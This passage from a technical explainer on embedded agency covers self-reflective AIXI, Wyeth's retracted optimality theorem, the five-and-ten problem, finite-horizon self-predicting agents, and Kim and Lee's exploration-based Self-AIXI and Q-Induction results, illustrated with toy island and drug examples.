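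### When the agent is almost certain it won't act

Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI would not need such accidents if it trusted itself. He summarized the idea as "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal." His theorem concerned a deterministic environment and an agent that gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it is in this environment and will keep choosing as it does now. If $\delta$ was small enough, the agent's value was supposed to come within any chosen margin of the best possible.

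Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, and the notice was still in place in May 2026. The proof expanded the value of each action as if the agent's later estimates were sound, but the agent can underestimate actions it wouldn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Predicting its own actions can lead the agent astray in the island example. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that it chooses as self-reflective AIXI does, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it acts at random. It is certain about everything else. Suppose also that self-reflective AIXI would stay on the island. To value the jump, the agent must work out what would follow if it jumped. The first hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so a jump would refute it and leave only the random one, under which the agent swims half the time. The jump is therefore worth 0.495 and staying is worth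 about 0.6, so the agent stays, which is consistent with the first hypothesis.

Raising the agent's trust in itself from 0.99 to 0.999999 doesn't help, because a jump would still eliminate all of that trust, and a jump is the case where the agent needs it.

The opposite outcome is equally consistent. If self-reflective AIXI would jump and then swim, the first hypothesis predicts this, so the jump is worth about 0.99 and the agent jumps. The same environment and the same degree of self-trust allow two different agents, and the definition does not favour the better one. Wyeth suggests that a special "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem, perhaps by selecting the better outcome.

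*Embedded Agency* describes a purely logical form of this difficulty, the five-and-ten problem. An agent has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and decides by looking for proofs about its own program. Suppose it will take the five. In ordinary logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is then true, because an if-statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the agent finds a proof of this statement, it takes the five, which makes the statement true, and it never considers what would really happen if it took the ten.

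Using probabilities makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. An agent can't calculate what follows from an action it gives probability zero, because the calculation divides by that probability. Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI's full mixture gives every finite history a probability above zero, so the division always works. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly assumes the same condition and calls it a grain of uncertainty. Adding just one completely random universe to the hypotheses is enough to meet it.

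But a very small probability can mislead the agent almost as badly as zero. Suppose a robot always pulls a lever. It is 99.9% sure that its hardware works, in which case it would press the button next to the lever once in a million steps. Otherwise its hardware is faulty and it acts at random, pressing the button half the time. If it did press the button, the probability of a fault would be

$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.000001}\approx0.998$$

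The robot therefore bases its estimate of the button's value almost entirely on what happens to broken robots. If they earn nothing, the estimate will be close to zero, even if pressing the button would double a working robot's income. AIXI avoids this problem because it doesn't treat its actions as evidence. Treating actions as evidence lets an agent reason about its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can also make the agent misread its own unusual actions.

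Wyeth also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of everything it was going to do. He leaves this as an open problem.

### Planning further ahead

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that assign probabilities to "universes", hypotheses that each contain both the agent and everything around it. If the true universe is among them, the agent's predictions of its percepts and actions become accurate along the history it experiences. To make this possible, the paper uses reflective oracles and also introduces an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture. The agent can ask this alternative oracle only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps.

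Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour, for the same reason as with the dogmatic prior. The paper proves that in any environment, any deterministic policy is the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts.

The paper also covers agents that plan $k$ steps and predict their own actions after that. With $k=1$, the agent chooses only the present action. For a fixed $k$, the proof that the agent comes close to the best policy according to its own beliefs requires the same condition on untaken actions as the proof for Self-AIXI, along with some other conditions. If $k$ grows without limit, the proof doesn't require the condition on untaken actions.

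On the island, two steps are enough. The agent plans to jump and then to swim, so it doesn't matter whether it would have predicted sinking. But longer plans bring back the mistake about the drug, because the agent assumes that it controls every action in the plan. With $\gamma=0.9$ as before, an agent that plans $k$ steps values the drug at

$$0.82-0.4\times0.9^{k}$$

This is 0.46 for $k=1$ and about 0.50 for $k=2$. Once $k$ reaches 29, the value is above 0.8 and the agent takes the drug. As the horizon grows, the agent becomes more like AIXI, including in assuming that it will always be in control.

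### Exploring to learn about oneself

Kim and Lee remove the condition on untaken actions differently, by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI. At each step, their agent takes a random action with probability $\tau$, so if there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, every plan of $L$ steps has a probability of at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$. If the agent's overall predictions become accurate enough, they must therefore be accurate about these plans too. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's value eventually comes within a $\tau$-dependent margin of the best possible. The proof still assumes that the agent's own policy is in its class, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

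On the island, an agent with two actions and $\tau=0.0001$ would jump by accident about once every 20,000 steps. In the water, it would almost certainly choose to swim.

The guarantee may take a very long time to apply. For Universal AI with Q-Induction, the agent for which Kim and Lee developed the proof, a margin of 0.1 at $\gamma=0.99$ means checking plans of about 390 steps. With two actions and $\tau=0.0001$, the proof's lower bound on the probability of such a plan is about $10^{-1677}$. The agent's prediction error has to fall to roughly that scale before the theorem applies. The agent may do well much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

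Q-Induction also predicts its own behaviour, though only indirectly, because the future reward it predicts depends on what it does later. If the drug scrambles its choices, it records the low rewards that follow and learns to value the drug correctly. But it can learn this only after taking the drug, and because it explores at a fixed rate, it will eventually try any lethal action available to it.

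Records of other agents' actions are a poor substitute for this agent's own experience. Suppose the records come from swimmers who jump in but then give up and sink nine times out of ten. Q-Induction learns that a jump is followed by a value of about 0.1, so it stays on the island, although it would have swum. AIXI would learn from the few who reached the other island that swimming works, and would plan to swim. Kim and Lee prove that there are classes of environments in which some policy can become optimal from another policy's records, and AIXI then does so too, but Q-Induction doesn't even come close to optimal.
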